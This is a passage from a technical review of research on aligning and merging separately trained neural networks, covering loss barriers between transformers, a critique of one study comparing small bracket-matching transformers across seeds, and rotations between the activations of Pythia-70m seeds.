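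The repair shows that an averaged network can perform poorly even when the two originals are well aligned. But the repaired network no longer lies on the line between the originals, so its loss does not measure the loss along that line.

### Transformers need more than permutations

Separately trained transformers also have large loss barriers between them before alignment. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, found a substantial barrier on the straight line between GPT-2 models trained with the same optimiser, although other paths of low loss connected the models.

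The first attempts to align transformers adapted the methods for image networks. Verma and Elbayad (*Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, 2024) permuted the units of BERT models so that paired units had correlated activations. Imfeld, Graldi and colleagues (*Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport*, 2023) used soft matching. According to Theus and colleagues, both methods lowered the barrier compared with plain averaging, but neither removed it.

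Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) added the rotations inside attention heads and found that doing so improved the merged models. However, they merged fine-tuned versions of pretrained transformers. Versions of the same pretrained model largely share their coordinates, so they are much easier to merge than models trained from different seeds.

Theus and colleagues were the first to remove the barrier between separately trained transformers. They trained small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, from four seeds on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These models had 6 layers, 8 heads and a residual stream of width 256. They also trained two small GPT-2 models with 6 layers and width 512 on BookCorpus, a collection of books. They measured all barriers on test data.

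| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching with permutations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching with a rotation of the stream | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Trained on the loss, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained on the loss, with a rotation of the stream | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The activation matching in the second row is Verma and Elbayad's method, which removes less than a tenth of the barrier for GPT-2. The largest gain comes from allowing the residual stream to rotate. Weight matching with a rotation uses no training data, but on CIFAR-10 and BookCorpus it does about as well as permutations trained directly on the loss. The two methods also differ little on CIFAR-100, where the standard error for weight matching is 0.21. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, repeated rounds of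 weight matching steadily lowered the barrier when the stream could rotate, until it levelled off after five rounds. When the stream could only be permuted, further rounds made no significant difference.

For a language model, a barrier of 4.35 means that the mixture at the worst point on the line gives the correct next token a probability about 77 times lower, on a geometric average, than the original networks do. The factor is about 4.8 for a barrier of 1.57 and about 1.5 for a barrier of 0.41.

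The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence than the vision results because it comes from one pair of models and the remaining 0.41 has at least two possible explanations. The two models may differ in a way that no symmetry can remove, or the alignment may have needed more training. Theus and colleagues trained the alignment for a quarter of a pass through the data, compared with five passes for the vision models.

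They also aligned vision transformers of different widths, 256 and 512, by placing the smaller residual stream inside the larger one. Mixtures made mostly of the larger network had no excess loss, but the loss rose noticeably near the smaller network.

Sweeney tested signed permutations, which lie between permutations and full rotations, on one pair of language models with different seeds. Each model had 4 layers, a residual stream of width 256 and about 10 million parameters, and was trained for 1,000 steps on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText dataset. The barrier was 1.68 without alignment, 0.66 with permutations and 0.42 with signed permutations. Sweeney fitted both alignments to activations, so neither was tuned to reduce the loss along the line. About half of the fitted signs were negative, as would be the case if they were random, but random signs would not be expected to lower the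 barrier. The result needs repeating on more pairs and on models trained for longer.

### Larger models and datasets

Tran and colleagues tested alignment on a wider range of datasets. They took a trained transformer, gave part of it new random weights, and retrained only that part from three seeds. They then aligned the resulting networks by matching weights. When the retrained part was only the first attention layer, the barrier almost vanished on every dataset. When it included all attention and feed-forward layers, the barrier vanished on small datasets such as CIFAR-10 and AG News, but not on ImageNet or three large text collections.

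| Part retrained from new seeds | Accuracy of the average, ImageNet | Loss of the average, WikiText-103 | Loss of the average, One Billion Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | 84.2% | 3.73 | 1.01 |
| First attention and feed-forward layers | 82.2% | 3.77 | 1.05 |
| All attention layers | 70.7% | 3.75 | 1.05 |
| All attention and feed-forward layers | 29.8% | 5.18 | 4.18 |

The ImageNet models in the last row had an accuracy of 85.2% and a loss of 0.66, while their average had a loss of 3.06. The barrier was therefore at least 2.4.

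Networks that share most of their weights are a much easier test. In the extreme case, two networks differ only in the final matrix that produces their scores. The usual classification loss is convex in those scores, so the barrier is zero no matter how different the two matrices are. The low barriers in the upper rows are therefore weak evidence about networks that share nothing.

In the experiments where only the first attention layer of a small transformer was new, pairing the heads without aligning their inner coordinates left 62–91% of the original loss barrier. Adding a rotation inside each head reduced this to 10–16%, and allowing any invertible matrix reduced it a little further. Weight matching chose a good order for the heads, but usually not the best one. Among the 24 possible orders of four heads, its choice ranked between second and fifth on average by loss barrier.

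The failures on large datasets don't prove that no good alignment exists. Tran and colleagues note that even if all of a deep transformer's symmetries were known, one generally could not prove that an alignment is the best one. Their method also did not rotate the residual stream. This omission may matter less here than it would for fully separate networks, because the runs shared every part that was not retrained. Shared embeddings, for example, would tie both streams to similar coordinates.

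Later results suggest that the search for an alignment was at least part of the problem. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) reports barriers close to zero on WikiText for language models with 160 million parameters, and small barriers for models with billions. For a large vision transformer, accuracy on ImageNet stayed above 69% along the whole line. Like Theus and colleagues, Li and Shen start from weight matching and then train the alignment on the loss of the mixtures. They keep the pairings of heads and neurons fixed and train only the continuous symmetries, such as the rotation of the stream and the matrices inside heads. The pairings from weight matching therefore seem good enough for low barriers even in large models.

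Li and Shen also transform both networks, where earlier methods transformed only one. They attribute much of their improvement to this, but it cannot lower the best possible barrier. A fixed symmetry $g$ acts on the weights as a linear map, so

$$g\cdot\big(\lambda\theta_A+(1-\lambda)\theta_B\big)=\lambda\,(g\cdot\theta_A)+(1-\lambda)\,(g\cdot\theta_B).$$

Applying $g$ to both networks thus applies it to every mixture, which leaves every mixture's function and loss the same. It follows that

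$$\text{Barrier}(g_A\cdot\theta_A,\ g_B\cdot\theta_B)=\text{Barrier}(\theta_A,\ g_A^{-1}g_B\cdot\theta_B).$$

One transformation could achieve anything that two achieve together, so the gain must come from an easier search. One possible reason is that the Cayley transform, one of the representations used for rotations, cannot produce a half turn but can produce two quarter turns that combine into one.

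### Why a low barrier does not establish a shared mechanism

Training an alignment on the loss finds whichever symmetry makes the mixtures of the two networks work best. For the small GPT-2 models, this includes fitting a rotation with 130,816 free dimensions. A low barrier on test data shows that the alignment did more than fit the training examples, and that some alignment makes the two networks compatible under averaging. It does not show that their paired parts do the same job.

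A control experiment by Theus and colleagues shows that the loss along the line can depend closely on which points are used to train the alignment. When they trained only on the midpoint, the loss was low there but considerably higher on either side. Drawing $\lambda$ between 0.4 and 0.6 gave more consistent results. When they drew $\lambda$ from the whole line, the loss near the midpoint was higher again.

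A low barrier does not require similar weights either. In Theus and colleagues' experiments, the Procrustes fit had already found the rotation that brought the weights closest together for its pairings. Training on the loss mainly changed that rotation, which removed the barrier without bringing those weights any closer. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025) reached a similar conclusion for permutations in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*. Weight matching found permutations that removed barriers but did not reduce the distance between the networks by much. These permutations mainly aligned the directions that each weight matrix stretches most.

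Zhang, Kim and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with two optimisers, AdamW and Muon. AdamW produced weight matrices with a few unusually large singular values, while the singular values from Muon were more concentrated. Rotations and permutations preserve singular values, so they could not make the two models' weights equal. A path of low loss still connected the models, but it was not a straight line. Along the path, the singular values changed gradually from one pattern to the other.

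A nearly flat line can even come from the wrong pairing. Recall networks E and F, where coordinate descent got stuck with every neuron paired with the wrong partner. For positive $x$, mixing the networks under that pairing gives

$$\big[(2-\lambda)^2(2+\lambda)+(1+\lambda)^2(3-\lambda)\big]\,x=(11+\lambda-\lambda^2)\,x.$$

The output is never more than about 2% above the correct $11x$, even though ablating a neuron would have a very different effect from ablating its partner. Averaging is unusually harmless in this example because all the weights are positive, but the example shows that the barrier is not a direct test of the pairing.

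Networks can also use different intermediate quantities and still mix well. Suppose that two networks receive inputs $x$ and $y$ and both output $x$:

$$f_1=\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(-x),$$
$$f_2=\tfrac12\big[\text{ReLU}(x+y)-\text{ReLU}(-x-y)+\text{ReLU}(x-y)-\text{ReLU}(y-x)\big].$$

The first reads $x$ directly, while the second computes the sum and difference of the inputs and combines them. Give both networks six hidden neurons, so that the first uses two and leaves four with zero weights, and the second uses only those four. In a mixture, the incoming and outgoing weights of the first network's neurons both shrink by $\lambda$, and those of the second network's neurons by $1-\lambda$. The output is therefore

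$$\big[\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\big]\,x.$$

The output of every mixture has the same sign as $x$, so if that sign decides between two classes, every mixture gives the same answers as the original networks. The midpoint runs both mechanisms side by side, and its output is half the correct size. This may raise the loss, but rescaling the output would correct it. No reordering or rescaling of neurons turns one network into the other, because they use different numbers of neurons.

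Accuracy along the line is thus a more lenient test than loss, and repairing activations makes loss a more lenient test too. The example requires idle neurons, which wide networks are more likely to have. This is one possible reason barriers fall as width increases, apart from wide networks learning more similar features.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues use spare width in a related way to prove a theorem about ReLU networks with one hidden layer that fit their training data perfectly. For the Muon optimiser, they proved that the solutions within its associated limit on weight size form a single connected set if the layer is wide enough. Their proof merges neurons that respond to the same training inputs and have outgoing weights of the same sign, which frees enough neurons to move from one solution to the other. The training loss stays at zero throughout, although the neurons divide the computation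 differently as the weights change.

High barriers are equally ambiguous. They can arise because the networks use different mechanisms, but also because the search stopped early or left out a symmetry, or because averaging reduced variance. Testing whether paired heads do the same job would require ablating them in both networks and comparing the effects, which Theus and colleagues did not do.

### Aligning three or more networks

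If separately trained networks shared one mechanism, mapping network A to B and then B to C should pair the same parts as mapping A to C directly. Low barriers between pairs do not guarantee this. If $g_B$ aligns B with A and $g_C$ aligns C with A, the aligned B and C may still have a high barrier between them, because neither $g_B$ nor $g_C$ was chosen to lower the loss on the line between them.

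Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) distinguished weak from strong linear connectivity in *Simultaneous Linear Connectivity of Neural Networks Modulo Permutation*. Under weak linear connectivity, every pair of networks has a permutation that removes the loss barrier between them, but the permutation may differ from pair to pair. Strong linear connectivity requires one permutation per network that works for all pairs at once. They concluded that existing evidence supported only the weak version. In their experiments with three networks, barriers fell as the networks became wider, which suggests that the strong version may hold under some conditions.

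According to Theus and colleagues, Ito and colleagues found that permutations from weight matching carry over between several networks better than those trained on the loss. Permutations trained on the loss may adapt too closely to the line they were trained on. This is a reason for caution about the lowest barriers between transformers, which all come from training on the loss. Theus and colleagues aligned only pairs of networks and left larger groups to future work.

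Sweeney gives an exact condition for a set of maps to be consistent. Let $G_{ij}$ be the signed permutation that a method finds from network $i$ to network $j$, with $G_{ji}=G_{ij}^{-1}$. One can choose a single set of coordinates for each network that agrees with all the maps if and only if the maps around every closed loop multiply to the identity. For three networks, this means

$$G_{AB}\,G_{BC}\,G_{CA}=I.$$

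The condition can expose errors even when the correct alignment is unknown. Passing it is weaker evidence than failing it, because some methods pass automatically. If B is always mapped to C through A, every loop closes, even if the maps to A are wrong. Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024) built this kind of consistency into *C²M³*, their method for merging several networks, so closed loops cannot test its results.

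Errors also accumulate when maps are combined. In Sweeney's 1,500-step fine-tuning runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B, matching two finished runs directly recovered 60.3% of coordinates, while matching each run to the shared base model and combining the two maps recovered 11.4%. The separate maps to the base had recovered 27.9% on average, so if their errors were independent, about 8% of coordinates would be correct in both. These runs shared an ancestor, so the percentages don't carry over to networks trained from different seeds. But the same accumulation of errors can make a method that looks adequate for one pair fail when someone uses it to follow a feature through several networks.

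## A small transformer compared weight by weight across seeds

A low loss barrier between two networks does not show whether their paired parts do the same job. McCann tested this more directly on a transformer small enough to inspect in full. After aligning networks trained from different seeds, McCann measured the remaining difference between their weights and compared the effects of removing matching components.

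### The task and the networks

The network reads a sequence of brackets of three kinds, such as round, square and curly. After each bracket it gives three outputs: which bracket it has just read, how many brackets are still open (up to eight), and whether the sequence has already broken the matching rules. For the sequence ( [ ] }, the first three depths are 1, 2 and 1. The fourth bracket does not match the one still open, so the third output changes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for the rest of the sequence. The training data mixed correctly matched sequences with random ones.

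The network has 104,448 weights, a residual stream of width 64, and two layers, each with four attention heads of size 16 and 256 ReLU neurons. It uses RMSNorm with folded gains, has no biases, and adds a fixed position signal to the residual stream instead of using rotary encoding.

McCann worked out what most of the heads do in the first trained network, seed 0. One head in the first layer attends equally to all the brackets so far and averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. After ( [ ], the average is 1/3, and the feed-forward layer multiplies it by the number of brackets to recover the depth of 1. A second head helps check that a closing bracket is the right kind, and the other two carry weaker copies of these signals. In the second layer, one head averages the errors found so far, which keeps the third output at 1 after any error. Two other heads in that layer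 have almost no effect on the output.

The networks for seeds 1 to 4 used seed 0's trained embedding and output matrices, which stayed frozen while everything else trained from new random weights. These matrices hold about 6% of the weights. McCann froze them so that all five networks would represent their inputs and outputs the same way and differ only in their inner layers. Another five networks, each trained from its own seed, shared no weights.

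### The four pass marks

McCann set four pass marks before the analysis. The first uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are equal.

| Mark | What it measures | Required value |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Average KL divergence between outputs | Below 0.0001 |
| Weights | Mean squared difference per weight in the worst-matching matrix, after alignment | Below 0.001 |
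| Causal effects | Correlation between predicted and measured effects of replacing an activation with its average | Above 0.99 |
| Predicted ablations | Correlation between predicted and measured increases in loss after ablation | Above 0.99 |

*Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's post about the experiment, describes the second mark as a limit on the largest difference in any single weight. The paper instead reports averages over a matrix, which is a more lenient test.

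The marks were meant to test an explanation of a single network, but three of them tested very little there. McCann had planned to write the explanation as a separate program but instead used seed 0 with its parts labelled, so the weight error was zero by construction. For the causal mark, the planned method predicted each effect from the gradient of the loss, but its predictions correlated with the measured effects at between −0.63 and 0.59 in the five networks. McCann replaced it with integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along the path from the average activation to the actual one. That sum equals the measured effect by definition, apart from numerical error, so correlations above 0.999 were guaranteed. Only the behaviour mark really tested seed 0 against the correct answers, and the network narrowly missed it, at 0.000174.

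Between seeds, all the marks can fail. Seed 0's outputs, weights and ablation effects then serve as predictions for another network.

### The alignment and its results

McCann aligned each of seeds 1 to 4 with seed 0 by a multi-start search. For each pair, the search used 16 random orders of the heads, each with and without a rotation of the residual stream, and ran these 32 configurations for six rounds of coordinate descent each. The search could reorder the heads, rotate the stream, reorder and rescale the neurons, and rotate the coordinates inside each head. A final step applied Cayley refinement to the rotation of the stream.

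| Seeds | KL divergence | Largest weight error after the search | After Cayley refinement | Correlation of ablation effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.000053 | 0.580 | 0.279 | 0.694 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.000190 | 0.540 | 0.280 | 0.541 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.000026 | 0.579 | 0.298 | 0.631 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.000024 | 0.490 | 0.264 | 0.524 |

Three of the four pairs pass the behavioural test. The outputs of each of seeds 1 to 4 are also closer to those of seed 0 than to the correct answers, which suggests that the networks tend to be unsure about the same inputs. Their largest errors are in the depth output, where they spread some probability over neighbouring depths.

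Every pair fails the other marks by a wide margin. Even after refinement, the weight errors are more than 260 times the limit. The causal and predictive marks share a column in the table because McCann computed both by replacing one component's output at a time with its average, and the paper notes that the two sets of values are identical. Seeds 0 and 4 have the smallest weight error but the lowest correlation between ablation effects, so the two measures rank the pairs differently.

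Among the fully independent networks, three of four pairs again passed the behavioural test, but the largest weight error was between 6.8 and 8.6. McCann traced the whole increase to the output matrices for bracket type and depth, so it does not show that the inner layers differ more. Some of the increase may not affect the function, because adding the same vector to every row of an output matrix shifts all of its scores equally and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The search does not include this symmetry. McCann reports no ablation correlations for the independent networks.

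### What the weight error counts

A control experiment shows that weight error is only loosely tied to behaviour. McCann made a decoy from seed 0 by averaging pairs of rows in the depth output matrix, so that its outputs no longer distinguished a depth of 0 from 1, or 2 from 3. The decoy's KL divergence from the correct answers rose to 0.226, nearly a thousand times the original value. Its weight error relative to seed 0 was 0.357, only slightly higher than the 0.26 to 0.30 for working networks from other seeds.

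An error of 0.28 is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the weights. If a matrix's entries have a mean square of $s^2$, its error is $s^2$ against a matrix of zeros and about $2s^2$ against an unrelated matrix with the same mean square. McCann does not report $s^2$ for the worst-matching matrices, so the alignment could have removed most of the difference between them or very little of it.

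Two of the heads have almost no effect on the output. Ablating either one changes the loss by less than 0.0001, although their OV products are about as large as those of working heads. Training therefore does nothing to make their weights similar across seeds. McCann finds that these heads account for a substantial part of the weight error but essentially none of the difference in behaviour. They also affect the alignment, because the search counts their weights as much as all others when it fits the rotation of the stream. Repeating the search without them would be a simple way to check this effect.

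The largest errors, though, are in the feed-forward matrices of the second layer, and unused heads cannot directly account for those. Spare neurons are a more likely source. McCann's hand-written version of the algorithm needs 15 neurons, while the trained network uses all 256 in each layer. With so many neurons, two networks can divide the same computation differently, as networks C and D did in the first section. McCann gives a similar explanation, that many settings of a layer's weights can produce the same inputs and outputs.

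### Whether the search was good enough

To support the conclusion that the remaining weight error is real, McCann's appendix reports aligning seed 0 with itself, which gives an error of about $10^{-10}$. But this alignment requires no change of coordinates, so it doesn't show that the search can find one when needed. The appendix has no test that aligns a network with a randomly transformed copy of itself, so an error of 0.5 could be what this search produces even for two copies of the same network in different coordinates.

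The paper is also unclear about how well the starts agreed. The appendix gives 0.49 to 0.58 as the range of all 32 configurations across the four pairs, but according to the main text and the per-seed results, these are only the best values for each pair. If so, the spread between starts is unknown.

The order of the heads is the easiest part to settle, because two layers of four heads have only $4! \times 4! = 576$ possible orders, few enough to try them all. A random sample of 16 orders has less than a 3% chance of including any particular one. The search may also have improved the orders as it ran, but the paper does not specify this.

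The search can also only rotate the coordinates inside a head, although the full symmetry group allows any invertible matrix there, as Wang and Wang confirm in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (2026). In McCann's network, the invertible matrices have 4,096 free dimensions and the rotations only 1,920. A head that differs from its partner only in having doubled queries and halved keys would therefore add to the error.

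Rotations would be enough if training balanced each pair of matrices, so that $W_QW_Q^\top = W_KW_K^\top$ in both networks. Weight decay favours this balance, but McCann's was very weak. With the usual form of AdamW, it would shrink the weights by less than 2% over a full run. Still, the missing symmetries act only on attention matrices, so including them could lower the largest error, which is in the feed-forward matrices, only by leading the search to a better rotation of the residual stream.

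The frozen matrices restrict that rotation, which must also apply to the embedding and the output, as Verma and Elbayad point out in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*. Seeds 0 to 4 have identical embedding and output matrices, so any rotation $R$ that changes them adds an error of

$$\lVert W_E - RW_E\rVert^2$$

for the embedding $W_E$, and a similar amount for each output matrix. For a random rotation, the expected cost is $2\lVert W_E\rVert^2$. The frozen matrices contain 91 vectors in a 64-dimensional space, and unless these happen to lie in a smaller subspace, only the identity leaves all of them unchanged. An exact match between two of these networks would therefore require no rotation at all.

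A rotated basis is therefore a poor explanation for weight error when the embedding and output matrices are shared. The inner layers can still write their intermediate results in different directions, but rotating the whole stream to undo this would also disturb the embedding and output. McCann acknowledges this drawback and suggests a weight score that ignores residual rotations. The fully independent networks avoid the problem because their embedding and output matrices can rotate with everything else.

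The Cayley refinement gives another reason to doubt the original search. Refinement could halve the largest error only if the search had not used a Procrustes fit, had given the matrices different importance, or had chosen a configuration without a rotation. McCann describes the refinement as the final step, but pairing the neurons again under the improved rotation might have lowered the error further.

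### Fitting weights and activations together

McCann also looked for one rotation to align both weights and activations, using the combined objective from the section on searching, $L(R) = (1-\lambda)\,E_{\text{weight}}(R) + \lambda\,E_{\text{activation}}(R)$, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. At $\lambda = 0$, the largest weight error was about 0.28. Every higher value produced a rotation that aligned both weights and activations worse than the one found at $\lambda = 0$. McCann concludes that the best rotations for weights and activations lie in "disconnected basins" of the objective, and presents this as the answer to the objection that more searching would help.

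The result shows that the optimisation failed. Let $R_0$ be the rotation found at $\lambda = 0$ and $R_1$ a rotation that is worse on both errors. For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, both terms of the objective are then at least as large at $R_1$ as at $R_0$, and at least one is larger, so

$$L(R_1) > L(R_0).$$

The optimiser therefore stopped at a rotation worse than one McCann already had. If the two goals really conflicted, one error would have fallen as the other rose. The failure is especially clear at $\lambda = 1$, where only the activation error remains and a Procrustes fit minimises it exactly.

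As printed, the formula also multiplies the weight error by −9 at $\lambda = 10$ and by −99 at $\lambda = 100$, so at these two largest values the objective rewards a poor match between weights. The code may have used a different formula, but if both terms had positive factors, the argument about $R_0$ and $R_1$ would apply to every $\lambda$. Starting each run from $R_0$ or from the Procrustes fit would be a better test.

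### Why a rotated basis cannot explain the ablation results

McCann presents the low ablation correlations as part of the evidence for the rotation hypothesis, that networks from different seeds compute the same function in rotated coordinates. But ablation effects cannot support this hypothesis, because rotating the residual stream does not change them. The next section covers the evidence from activations.

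Let $h$ be the stream, $c_k$ the part of it that component $k$ writes, and $\bar c_k$ the average of $c_k$ over many inputs. Ablating the component changes the stream to $h - c_k + \bar c_k$. In a network whose stream has been rotated by $R$, the component writes $Rc_k$, with average $R\bar c_k$, so the ablated stream is

$$Rh - Rc_k + R\bar c_k = R\,(h - c_k + \bar c_k).$$

Later layers cancel $R$ just as they do without ablation. Sweeney notes that this leaves their queries, keys, values and feed-forward activations unchanged, so the loss rises by the same amount as in the original network.

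The other symmetries don't change the ablation effects either. Matrices inserted inside a head cancel before the head writes to the stream, and reordering or rescaling neurons doesn't change the layer's total output. Reordering heads changes only which effect belongs to which head index. If seed $k$ were an exact rotated copy of seed 0 with its heads correctly paired, the correlation would be 1 even if the search had found a completely wrong rotation.

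The correlations may therefore be low because the search paired the wrong heads or because the networks divide the computation differently among their components.

Each correlation rests on only ten components, eight heads and two feed-forward layers, and their effects are very uneven. In seed 0, ablating the head that counts depth raises the loss by 23.00, while ablating an unused head barely changes it. Suppose that two networks have identical effects $x_1, \dots, x_{10}$ but the search swaps two heads with effects $a$ and $b$. The correlation then falls from 1 to

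$$r = 1 - \frac{(a-b)^2}{\sum_k (x_k - \bar x)^2}.$$

Suppose the effects are 23, 5, 2 and 1 for the first-layer heads; 6, 1, 0 and 0 for the second-layer heads; and 12 and 10 for the feed-forward layers. The sum in the denominator is then 480. Swapping the heads with effects 23 and 5 lowers the correlation to about 0.33. Even swapping those with effects 5 and 2 lowers it to 0.98, which is below the pass mark. Two networks with the same mechanism could therefore fail because of one wrongly matched pair of heads.

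McCann's existing measurements could show whether pairing the wrong heads is enough to explain the results. Reordering heads does not change the average or spread of their effects, so sorting each layer's heads by effect in both networks and pairing them in that order gives the highest possible correlation. If that correlation were below 0.99, no pairing could reach the threshold, and the networks would have to differ in how much they depend on particular components. If it were above 0.99, the pairing alone could explain the failure, although heads with equal effects need not do the same job. A high correlation would not establish that the effects are equal either, since it would be 1 if every effect were twice as large in one network.

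### How bracket-matching networks divide the work

Other studies of bracket matching make it plausible that separately trained networks divide the task differently among their components. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer from 40 random initialisations. With only one head per layer, there are no heads to match within a layer, and no symmetry changes how much a head attends to each token. All the networks were at least 97% accurate at predicting closing brackets. On one test sequence, the average squared difference between two networks' attention patterns was 2.20, compared with 2.85 between random patterns.

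No alignment could remove these differences, but they may matter little for the computation. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can generate correctly matched sequences of any length even when its attention is uniform. When they fixed the first layer so that it passed on only each bracket's kind and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24. McCann's frozen matrices are a similar but weaker restriction, so networks that share no weights could differ more.

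Networks trained from different seeds can even learn different rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of one kind of bracket. Two rules fitted the training data equally well: the brackets must be properly nested, or there must only be equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on data like the training data. On sequences such as ) (, where the rules disagree, networks with two or three layers followed one rule or the other depending on their seed and training settings. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used a similar task and changed the share of networks that learned each rule by giving some training examples more weight.

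McCann's seeds had less scope to differ in this way, because their training data included random sequences and gave the correct depth after every bracket. But Li and colleagues also found differences among networks that followed the nesting rule. Some had heads that attended to the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Others had heads whose attention to those places depended on how the sequence ended. When all attention was made uniform, networks with the first type of head generally followed the nesting rule less often on unfamiliar sequences, and networks with the second type followed it more often.

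Ablation can also miss a component's role when another component takes over. In Li and colleagues' experiments, uniform attention had large effects on unfamiliar sequences but lowered accuracy on familiar data by only 0.6% on average. They suggest that backup circuits may compensate on familiar data. This could also affect McCann's comparison, since two heads in seed 0 carry weaker copies of the main signals. If another seed split the depth signal more evenly between two heads, ablating either one might do much less damage, even if both networks counted depth the same way.

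McCann assigned roles to heads only in seed 0. Doing the same for the other seeds would help distinguish the explanations. One way is to ablate each head and measure the effects on the outputs for bracket type, depth and validity separately. If every network had one head that mattered mainly for depth, but the search had paired it with a head that did something else, the pairing would be wrong. If several heads shared that role in some networks, the networks would differ in how they divide the computation among heads.

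## Rotations between the activations of separately trained language models

The direct evidence for the rotation hypothesis comes from activations. McCann ran the same text through pairs of networks, fitted a rotation between their residual streams, and tested whether tools built for one network worked on the other with that rotation applied. The tests used the bracket-matching networks and nine seeds of Pythia-70m, a language model with six layers and a residual stream of width 512.

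### Moving an autoencoder to another seed

For each Pythia seed, McCann trained sparse autoencoders with 4,096 features at seven points in the residual stream: before the first layer and after each of the six. The score was explained variance,

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \hat h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $h_i$ is the activation at token $i$, $\hat h_i$ its reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always outputs the average scores 0.

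McCann applied seed 1's autoencoders to the activations of the other eight seeds, first directly and then after rotating those activations toward seed 1's with a Procrustes fit. The tests on bracket-matching networks followed the same procedure, with seed 0 as the reference in the group that shared its embedding and output matrices.

| | Bracket networks, shared embedding and output | Bracket networks, nothing shared | Pythia-70m |
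|---|---|---|---|
| EV without rotation | Negative at every internal point | −1.53 to −0.58 | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| EV after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Distance of the rotation from the identity | 9.4 to 10.7 | 10.80 to 11.25 | 31.99 on average |
| $\sqrt{2d}$ | 11.31 | 11.31 | 32.00 |

On Pythia, the scores without rotation are negative from the third layer on. Applying one rotation per pair of seeds and location brings them close to the autoencoder's scores on the network it was trained on. McCann concludes that the seeds have the same features up to a rotation, and that these rotations are uniformly random.

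### What the recovered variance shows

A control on the bracket-matching network weakens the first conclusion. McCann passed Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations through the autoencoders, and they explained 0.94 to 0.98 of its variance. *Features of SAEs are universal* uses this result to stress how poorly the autoencoders reconstruct unrotated activations. But it also shows that they can reconstruct inputs that correspond to no bracket sequence almost as well as the rotated activations.

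The reason is easiest to see if the autoencoder is close to a linear map $M$ on centred activations. Its average squared error is then

$$\operatorname{tr}\big[(I-M)\,\Sigma\,(I-M)^\top\big],$$

which depends on the activations only through their covariance $\Sigma$. If two networks spread their variance over their principal directions in the same proportions, some rotation gives them the same covariance, even if they respond to individual tokens in unrelated ways. The recovered variance may therefore show little more than matched covariance. A rotation that lined up the principal directions in order of size, without using the pairing of tokens, would test this. McCann does not report that control, or a noise baseline for Pythia.

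High explained variance is not good evidence that a model has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap et al. trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these autoencoders had reconstruction scores similar to those of autoencoders for trained models.

The negative scores are ambiguous too. A reconstruction that is the right size but unrelated to the activation gets a score of about −1, because the two variances add up. A score of −2.11 must have some further cause, such as reconstructions that are too large or a difference between the networks' average activations. The Procrustes fit uses centred activations, so part of the recovery could come from correcting the average. Correcting only the average would show how much of the recovery it explains.

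McCann also trained and evaluated the autoencoders on the same 65,536 tokens, and the paper mentions no held-out text for scoring the rotations. If each rotation was fitted on all of these tokens, 33.6 million activation values determined its 130,816 free parameters, so overfitting was probably modest. It could have been greater if the fit used a smaller batch.

A fitted rotation does not always help. In results from Sweeney, an autoencoder trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B had an error of 67% of the variance when applied unchanged to the mathematics model derived from that model. After a rotation fitted on encyclopedia text, the error rose to 112%. The fit could have chosen to leave the coordinates unchanged, so the increase must come from a difference between the fitting and test data, or because a Procrustes fit does not minimise the autoencoder's error.

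### Whether features fire on the same tokens

If a feature is active on the same tokens in two models, covariance cannot explain the match. McCann ran the same text through two models trained from different seeds, encoded both sets of activations with one autoencoder, and correlated each feature's activity in one model with its activity in the other across tokens.

| | Bracket networks, shared embedding and output | Pythia-70m |
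|---|---|---|
| Average correlation without rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.009 to 0.075 |
| Average correlation after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.252 to 0.437 |

The increase on Pythia is the study's best evidence that the rotation matches content as well as covariance, because unrelated noise would give correlations near zero. But a correlation of 0.437 means that one seed's activity predicts only about 19% of the variance in the other's, and 0.252 means about 6%. Depending on the layer, between 15% and 51% of features have a correlation above 0.5. By this measure, the rotation misses most of the variance, although McCann describes what it misses as a small residual.

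Part of the shortfall may come from the autoencoder. Its features switch on at a threshold, so a small difference in the input can turn one on or off. The correlations were 0.96 to 1.00 on the bracket network's own activations, but in that comparison the input did not differ. Adding noise as large as the rotation's error to one network's activations would show how much the thresholds contribute.

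A rotation that is a symmetry of the weights must also be the same at every layer, because all layers share one residual stream. McCann fitted a separate rotation at each of the seven points for each of eight pairs of networks, 56 in total. The paper does not report whether the seven rotations for a pair agree. If a rotation fitted after the third layer also worked after the fifth, the two networks would plausibly differ by a single choice of coordinates. The result would show only that activations are similar at each layer, not that one network is a rotated copy of the other, if every layer needed its own rotation.

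### Testing whether the rotations are uniformly random

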